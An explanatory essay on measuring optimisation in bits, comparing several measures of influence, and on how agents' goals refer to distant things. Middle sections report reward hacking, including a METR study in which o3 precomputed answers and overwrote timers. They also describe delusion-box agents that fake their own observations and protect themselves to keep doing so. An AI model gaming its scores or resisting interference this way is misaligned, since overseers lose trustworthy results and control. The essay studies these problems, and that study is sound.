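D(X₁|X₀) is the divergence that remains in the messenger's words once we know what the sender said. It is zero because the messenger makes mistakes at the same rate in both distributions. D(X₀|X₁) is the divergence that remains in the sender's words once we know what the messenger said, and it can't be negative. So D(X₀) is at least as large as D(X₁). In the example, D(X₀|X₁) is 0.47 bits, which is the divergence lost at the first messenger. The same argument applies to every later step.

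The proof requires, first, that only the optimiser differs between the two distributions. If changing the sender also made the messengers more careful, D(X₁|X₀) would no longer be zero. Second, each layer must include every route by which the optimiser affects the next one. If the sender also telephoned the last person in the line, that person could receive more bits than the messengers in between.

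The theorem allows the target to receive more bits than any single variable near the agent. Wentworth compares optimisation at a distance to a phased array, a set of small antennas whose waves add up to one strong wave. Suppose an agent influences 101 independent switches, raising each one's probability of being on from 50% to 60%. Each switch receives only 0.03 bits, but the probability that a majority are on rises from 50% to about 98%, a change of about 0.86 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because the 101 switches together receive about 2.9 bits.

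### The choice of baseline

The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. Wentworth mentions several possibilities for a system's direct outputs, including uniform randomness, the outputs of an untrained neural network, or the first attempts of a program that searches for better ones. He says that these have different interpretations and uses, and the theorem holds for all of them. For the sender who says "yes", the choice makes this difference:

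| Messengers so far | Baseline: a coin toss | Baseline: always "no" | Baseline: always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | Infinite | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 2.54 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.32 bits | 1.40 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.01 bits | 0.03 bits | 0 bits |

The divergence is infinite whenever something happens that had no chance of happening in the baseline. This is a problem if the baseline is that the agent does nothing, which may seem the most natural choice. One reader imagined an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, or 36 million in an hour. If the baseline is random button-pressing, a player can apply at most 36 million bits to the game in that hour. So anything the player can make certain, such as every character dying at once, must have had a chance of at least 1 in 2³⁶,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ under random pressing. But another reader pointed out that when nobody is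 playing, nobody presses any buttons. With that baseline, a single press has an infinite divergence and the theorem gives no limit.

Noise between the agent and the target makes the figure finite again, as the table shows, but it doesn't determine which column to use. The measure also doesn't exclude the rock by itself. The rock's atoms still forming a rock tomorrow counts for an enormous number of bits if the baseline scatters them at random, but for none if the baseline leaves the rock alone.

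*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, also relies on a default distribution. A commenter argued that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically". For example, it should be harder to get a taco in a desert than in Berkeley. We can express this by giving tacos a lower default probability in the desert, but to choose that probability we already need to know how hard it is to get one. The objection seems right if we want a single true measure of how much an agent optimises. It is less of a problem if we want to compare two particular situations, such as a company with and without its present manager, because the comparison supplies the baseline.

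### Small choices with large effects

Suppose someone sends a distant computer a few lines of code that start a superintelligent AI, which then rearranges the whole world. If the code is 125 characters long, at 8 bits each, random typing would produce it with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Relative to random typing, sending the code applies at most 1,000 bits of optimisation to the world, however much the world changes, yet its influence seems far greater than that.

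Wentworth accepts the figure and says it still makes sense. With those 1,000 bits, the sender can only choose a future that random typing had at least a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of bringing about. To give the AI a more specific goal, the sender would need a longer message. To measure how much the AI itself steers the world, we have to use a different baseline, in which the AI exists but acts at random. Against this baseline, the AI could apply far more than 1,000 bits.

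Optimisation power, measured in bits, depends on how precisely an agent selects an outcome, not on how much is at stake. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, setting it takes one bit of optimisation, the same as setting a hall light switch.

Observations raise a separate problem because they can change how much influence a system has. Consider a light on a staircase that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Someone has set the upstairs switch at random, and you control the downstairs one. If you can't see the upstairs switch, the light has a 50% chance of being on whatever you do, so you have no influence over it. If you can see it, you can make sure the light is on. Observing one bit gives you one more bit of optimisation.

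To apply the loss theorem to the light, the layer has to include both switches, because the upstairs switch also affects the light. You set your switch to the opposite of the one upstairs, so it is up half the time, just as it would be if you set it at random. Your switch alone therefore receives no bits, although the light receives one. In the baseline, the four combinations of the two switches are equally likely. When you can see the upstairs switch, only two of the four ever occur, so the pair receives 1 bit, the same as the light.

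Observing *n* bits can add more than *n* bits of optimisation, contrary to a conjecture by Wentworth. He tested the conjecture by giving the agent a random goal and measuring how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. One counterexample is a machine that stores a million-bit message only if the user first enters a random 50-bit password. Someone who has to guess the password can expect to control about a billionth of a bit, while someone who has seen it controls about a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of optimisation.

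Observing one bit is enough if the password is only one bit long. Without seeing it, the user guesses correctly half the time and so controls about half a million bits on average. Seeing it adds another half a million. A longer message would increase the gain, as the blogger dr s (2023) agrees in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*.

But passwords work only because someone has built a machine that responds to them. According to dr s, anyone who uses a password also relies on knowing a lot about the machine's rules. Those rules, written out in full, would take more bits than the user gains. But the user may know a compressed version of them, so this argument doesn't rescue the conjecture. It does suggest that large gains from small observations depend on how the world is already arranged, much as the effect of the few lines of code did.

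### Other measures of influence

Wentworth's measure says nothing about whether an agent gets what it wants. Yudkowsky's earlier measure starts from the agent's preferences. It takes the probability, under the baseline, of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good)

The second best of eight equally likely outcomes, for example, scores −log₂ (2/8) = 2 bits.

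Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition covers the optimiser and what it optimises together, as one system. It requires a tendency to reach the targets rather than a single success, and it doesn't measure optimisation in bits.

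Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent could affect what its sensors later register, whether or not it does so. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and those later sensor readings, over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. Wentworth's test with random goals is similar, except that the agent needn't be able to see the outcome.

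We can compare all four using a round version of the marble box, with 16 slots around the edge. Ana can tilt the box north, south, east or west while it shakes, and each direction sends the marble to a different group of four slots. She wants the marble to land in any of the four northern slots. The baseline is the box shaken without any tilt, when every slot is equally likely.

| Measure | Ana tilts the box north | Ana tilts it south by mistake | A fixed wedge tilts it north | Ana leaves it flat |
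|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits by Ana's preferences | 0.5 bits on average |
| Flint's definition | Optimising system | Optimising system | Optimising system | Not one |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits for the wedge | 2 bits |

Ana's mistake shows the main difference between Wentworth's measure and Yudkowsky's. She has confined the marble just as narrowly as before, but to slots she doesn't want. By Yudkowsky's measure she has failed, but only because we already know what she wants. If we could choose her preferences after seeing the result, we could give any outcome a high score. In Yudkowsky's example, someone tosses a coin 30 times, and we could always suppose that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that occurred, which would be worth 30 bits. He answers that a description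 of a mind's goals and power has to shorten our description of future events by more than its own length. Wentworth later proposed a similar test for whether something looks optimised.

When Ana leaves the box flat, the marble still has a 1 in 4 chance of landing in the north, which would score 2 bits. Yudkowsky's measure therefore gives an average of 0.5 bits even though she has done nothing. So a high score for a single outcome is evidence of optimisation, but not proof.

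A ranking of outcomes also leaves out how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that includes this, but utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a sensible measure shouldn't change when we shift or rescale them. One proposal avoids this difficulty by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. But then we can push an agent's score as close to zero as we like by adding a terrible enough outcome that never happens. The review doesn't find a measure that meets all its requirements.

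Empowerment is 2 bits in every case that involves Ana, because she always has four distinguishable options. The wedge has zero empowerment, because it can't do anything else. Each tilt would also be worth 2 bits by Wentworth's measure if the baseline were a random choice among the four tilts. But empowerment doesn't measure whether Ana has done anything, and it would be zero if she couldn't see where the marble landed.

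Flint's definition includes the robustness that Wentworth's account leaves out. While Ana holds the box at an angle, the marble returns to the same side after a knock, wherever it started. If she set the box flat again and stopped shaking it, a later knock could move the marble away for good. But the definition treats Ana and the wedge alike. Like Nagel's account of goals, it also covers a marble in an ordinary bowl. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization". Most definitions include them, although people are usually interested in optimisation because its results are surprising or impressive.

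## Where influence and reference come apart

Wentworth's measure gives Ana and a fixed wedge the same score for tilting a box, although only Ana has any idea where the marble should go. This suggests that steering a distant state and representing it are different relations. But the two are so similar mathematically that they might seem to be one relation described in opposite directions.

### The same noise in both directions

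In the line of messengers who sometimes reverse a "yes" or "no", a sender who always says "yes" applies 0.53 bits of optimisation to the first messenger's word and 0.32 bits to the second's. If the sender instead reports the result of a coin toss, the first messenger's word carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin and the second's carries 0.32 bits.

The figures match for a general reason. If A is the sender's word and X is what some messenger says, one can write their mutual information as

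I(A;X) = Σ p(a) D(a), where D(a) = Σ p(x|a) log₂ [ p(x|a) / p(x) ]

With the coin toss as the baseline, D(a) measures, in bits, how much the sender optimises X by saying *a*. The mutual information is therefore the average of D(a) over the sender's possible choices. The data-processing inequality and the loss theorem for optimisation describe the same kind of noisy channel. Input noise limits what a thermostat's strip can register about the room, just as output noise limits what its switch can do to the room.

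When messengers pass a word down a line, the last one has some information about the sender's word but no influence over it. The sender influences the last messenger but may never learn what that messenger said. Unlike information and influence, reference makes it possible for something to be correct or incorrect.

A landslide that dams a river can turn a valley into a lake, but it doesn't represent the valley. If the rocks had come down on the other side of the mountain, the landslide would not have made a mistake or failed to reach a goal. Thinkers can also affect things they don't represent. People who burned coal in 1800, for example, helped to warm the climate without knowing that they could.

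A historian is in the opposite position. She may believe, rightly or wrongly, that a fire destroyed a Roman fort, but nothing she does now changes the probability that there was a fire, so she applies no bits of optimisation to it. If she changes what people think about the fire, her effect is on those people.

### Agents as mirrors

If influence and reference are separate relations, we need to explain why they go together in someone who plans a party and then holds it. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the theory of agents, has proposed that an ideal agent mirrors the causal structure of its environment. When we read a news article, we work backwards from the light at our eyes to the page, the journalist and the events. When we plan a party, we also work backwards, from the party we want to the guests who would make it good, and then to the invitations. In both cases we reason from effects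 to causes, either from the present to the past or from an imagined future to the present. The agent connects the two kinds of reasoning by predicting forwards from what it has inferred.

Ruthenis accepts that no agent could mirror everything, since it would have to be at least as big as the universe. Real agents would need approximations and shortcuts. He also says he is unsure whether the idea is a real insight or a fake framework.

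The proposal explains quite well why one causal model can serve both purposes. If you know that invitations bring guests, you can infer from a crowded house that someone sent invitations, and you can send some to fill your own house. The proposal also fits the two cases above, because a landslide has no such model and the historian uses hers only to infer what happened in the past.

The comparison between inference and planning is less exact than it seems. Ruthenis treats a utility function as a target distribution, which gives more probability to better outcomes. Maximising expected utility then amounts to minimising the cross-entropy

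−Σ p(x) log₂ u(x)

where u is the target distribution and p is the distribution that the plan produces. Suppose the target gives a garden party 0.7 and an indoor party 0.3. A plan that matches these probabilities scores 0.88 bits, while one that always produces a garden party scores 0.51. So the best plan makes the likeliest target outcome certain, as a reader of the proposal pointed out. A good belief doesn't work this way. Someone whose evidence makes rain 70% likely shouldn't become certain of rain.

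The symmetry between perception and planning also doesn't determine what the agent's states are about. We can trace an observation back to the page, the journalist or the events, and we still need a way to decide where to stop, which is the distality problem. Planning has to start from a target, so the proposal assumes a goal that already has content. If that goal concerns something nearby, such as the agent's own observations, working backwards from it can lead to actions that nobody wanted.

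### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between an agent and its environment and can replace any observation the environment sends with another. The agent programs the box as part of its action, so it can choose what it observes.

Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents would use the box. One agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that it receives as part of each observation, and it can set the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. They argue that if its average reward would otherwise be *r*, it will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to having one, if not sooner. When *r* is 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

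A second agent tries to reach a goal quickly, and certain observations count as reaching it. Suppose each step of delay halves the value of success, and the real goal takes five steps to reach, while the box can fake the observations in one. The agent will then use the box even if it thinks the chance of having one is only slightly above 1 in 16. An agent that tries to predict its observations will also use the box, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it has chosen itself. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results but don't prove them rigorously.

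The name "delusion box" is slightly misleading, because the reward-seeking agent may know that its reward no longer has anything to do with the world. It has succeeded if its goal is to receive a high reward, and has failed only if its goal was about whatever the designers meant the reward to indicate.

An agent whose goal is about a signal next to it may still have a lot of influence over distant things. Ring and Orseau consider environments that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about survival, because it must survive to keep running the "delusion box" that lets it alter its own inputs. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

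### A score instead of a task

Trained systems sometimes treat their scores in a similar way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model o3 on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the model exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs instead of doing the task as intended. In one task, where the score depended on how fast a script ran, this happened in all 21 runs. The model worked out the answer in advance and stored it, so the script only appeared to be fast. In another task it sometimes overwrote the timer, which is very like using a delusion box.

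This behaviour was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on another set of tasks. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the setup was different. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with such evaluations, warns that these rates are specific to particular tasks and setups. Exploit rates also vary by model, from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026).

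The 21 runs show what o3's actions steered when the score and the task diverged, but not whether any state inside it represented the score as a goal. Models that represent an evaluator better also don't always exploit it more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compares how well models can describe what an evaluator will accept with how often they exploit it. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest of the models compared on the first measure, at 0.82, but its exploitation rate of 0.48 was lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that safety training partly suppressed the behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it.

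### Utility over a modelled world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a remedy for the delusion box. He notes that he cares about his dogs even when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from his model of the world rather than from what he sees. An agent could similarly learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the states in that model, weighted by their probabilities.

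One of his examples has a hidden switch that takes a new random position every four steps. The agent has a light that shows the switch's position, but it can also set the light. At each step it guesses the next position and scores 1 if it is right. If it only watches the light, it is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. The result of tampering with the light depends on whether the agent's utility concerns the light or the switch.

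| What the agent does | Utility defined over the light | Utility defined over the modelled switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the light alone | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Sets the light to match its guess | 1 | 0.5 |

If the agent's utility is defined over the switch, it leaves the light alone, because tampering with the light would remove information it needs. The agent can learn that the switch and the light are different things because the light usually returns to its earlier state when the agent stops setting it. Something other than the light must have kept the position in the meantime.

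Hibbard shows this for only two examples and doesn't prove it for agents in general. His argument also depends on the world being partly unpredictable. If the switch followed a fixed pattern, the agent could learn the pattern and would then have no reason to keep the light accurate. The agent's model must also be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

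The remedy also assumes that we can say what the goal is about before the agent has a model. The designer has to write a description, such as "the variable that the light shows" or "John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to find something in its learned model that fits. Hibbard accepts that the agent may find no match, or several, but he thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions. He may be right, but then the goal is about something beyond the sensors only because the description already was.

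### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes the same difficulty for human goals. Most of the variables in a person's model of the world are latent, meaning the person infers them instead of observing them directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are all latent, since only light, sound and the like reach the senses. Human goals mostly concern such variables. For example, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily. Believing it isn't enough to fulfill that goal, and the person may never find out whether it is true.

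Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in somebody else's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do, and what "correspond" means. He calls this the pointers problem because our latent variables seem to point to real things. "Tree" probably does, since examining one tree tells us about others, and even an alien could notice the pattern. But someone who wants ghosts to be happy wants more than to believe that they are, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what else could satisfy that person.

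Watching what people do won't always settle what they want. Suppose my utility is

my sister's happiness + *w* × a stranger's happiness

and nothing I do affects the stranger. I will make the same choices whether *w* is 1, 0 or −1, although in the first case I wish the stranger well and in the last I wish them harm. So a goal can be about something that its owner has no influence over, and no measure of influence will detect it. This also limits accounts that identify goals by the outcomes to which behaviour persistently returns.

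An AI that learns what people want by asking them can end up targeting the signs of a state instead of the state itself. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible futures and asks them to rank the pictures. People give low ranks to futures with mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to prefer mass killings that stay out of the news. People could rank the AI's actions instead, but they would have to predict all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their models of the world at all. Someone in the Middle Ages, for example, could hardly have assessed a plan that used genetic engineering.

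An AI trying to help a person may therefore predict badly if it uses the person's model, but if it uses a better one, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. Demski replies that the AI should learn how people would want to revise their own beliefs, because the right way to replace a mistaken concept depends partly on what they care about. If an AI believes the moon is made of cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the person has no reason to trust its plans for the moon, even if it has their goals exactly right. Wentworth agrees that this matters, but thinks there is probably also a general method for matching variables between models, which would sometimes find no match.

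### Goals that outlive their concepts

The same problem can arise within one agent when it learns something new. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to describe its environment. An agent that has learned classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

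He solves this by translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. He chooses this translation together with one in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as well as possible. He measures the errors by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

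He tests this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it then discovers that there are five places. The best translation his program found was approximately:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each |
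| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, which seems correct. If its goal had been to stand at the old place 2, the new place 2 would have a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. These utilities are a sensible compromise, though the old goal didn't require them.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones. It also always maps each new state to a distribution over the old states, so if the old model contained happy ghosts and unhappy ghosts, the method would give both counterparts in the new model, even if there were never any ghosts.

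It may be better to start with concepts that don't depend on a single theory. In a dialogue about how to identify such concepts, a researcher called Daniel suggests that the concept of a chair should contain only what many theories of chairs have in common. Someone who learns that chairs are made of quantum fields can then keep using the concept. The other speaker doubts that the concept has survived. We may keep our old, false physics just because it is an easy way to work out how to carry a chair.

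### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are an attempt to say exactly which concepts will carry over. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

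1. Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent explains everything that connects them.
2. Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, meets both conditions. We can estimate the temperature well from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one part from the details of a distant part.

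Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent meets the mediation condition and Alice's is natural, then hers is a function of his. Once we know Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But we can work out Alice's latent from either of them, and we always get the same answer. Two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has just one possible value.

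They also prove that nothing weaker would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once we know X₁ it can't vary, so it is trivially independent of X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, a function of X₂.

The theorem still gives useful limits when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, note whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeat the process with the same coin. The second set of tosses nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

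Natural latents help with part of the distality problem. Suppose a room is either warm or cold and has two groups of 25 sensors each. Each sensor is independently wrong 10% of the time. The state of the room is very nearly a natural latent of the two groups' readings, because a majority vote in either group would be wrong less than once in a million. The reading of one sensor isn't, because that sensor's mistakes can't be inferred from the other group. The weather isn't either, unless it completely determines the state of the room, because it doesn't fully explain why the groups agree.

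But any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so the conditions can't separate things that always occur together. "Most of the first group's sensors are warm" satisfies them almost as well as "the room is warm". The result also depends on what we choose as X₁ and X₂. If they were two clear photographs of one thermostat's strip, the natural latent would be the bend in the strip, not the temperature of the room. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide up what they observe.

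Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem applies only where the two agents make the same predictions. De Blanc's agent doesn't meet this condition, because its old and new models differ on how many steps it takes to cross the corridor. Finding latents inside a trained network is also difficult in practice because, as Daniel points out, a latent found in the network's activations on some examples may not stay the same on new ones.

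Even where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell leave open which words refer to them. Suppose a woman believes that a ghost rattles the shutters at both ends of her house, and she wants the ghost to be happy. The natural latent behind the two rattles might be the strength of the wind. We could then use the theorem to translate "the ghost is restless tonight" into a statement about the wind, which would predict the rattling quite well. But it seems wrong to conclude that she wants the wind to be happy.
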